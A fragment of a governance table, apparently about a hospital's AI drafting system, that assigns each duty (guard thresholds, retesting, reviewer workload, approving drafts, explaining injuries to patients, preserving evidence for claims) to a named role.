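| Retrieval, coded rules and missing data | Integrator's technical lead | Results on local cases | Deadlines for repairs, liability insurance |
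| Guard policy and threshold | Chief pharmacist | Miss and false-alarm rates | What the guard's supplier says it can't detect |
| Changes to tests or records | Head of the laboratory or records office | Notice to the integrator, retest results | No change before a successful retest |
| Time and training for reviewers | Medical director | Workloads, catch rates | The most drafts a doctor may review per shift |
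| Approving a draft | Treating doctor | What the screen showed and what she changed | She may reject any draft without a penalty |
| Explaining an injury to the patient | Senior doctor in charge | A written account in plain language | The hospital doesn't wait for its suppliers to agree on fault |
| Handling claims and reports | Head of legal affairs | Logs and the exact system version | Suppliers preserve evidence for at least ten years, the normal limit for claims under the directive |
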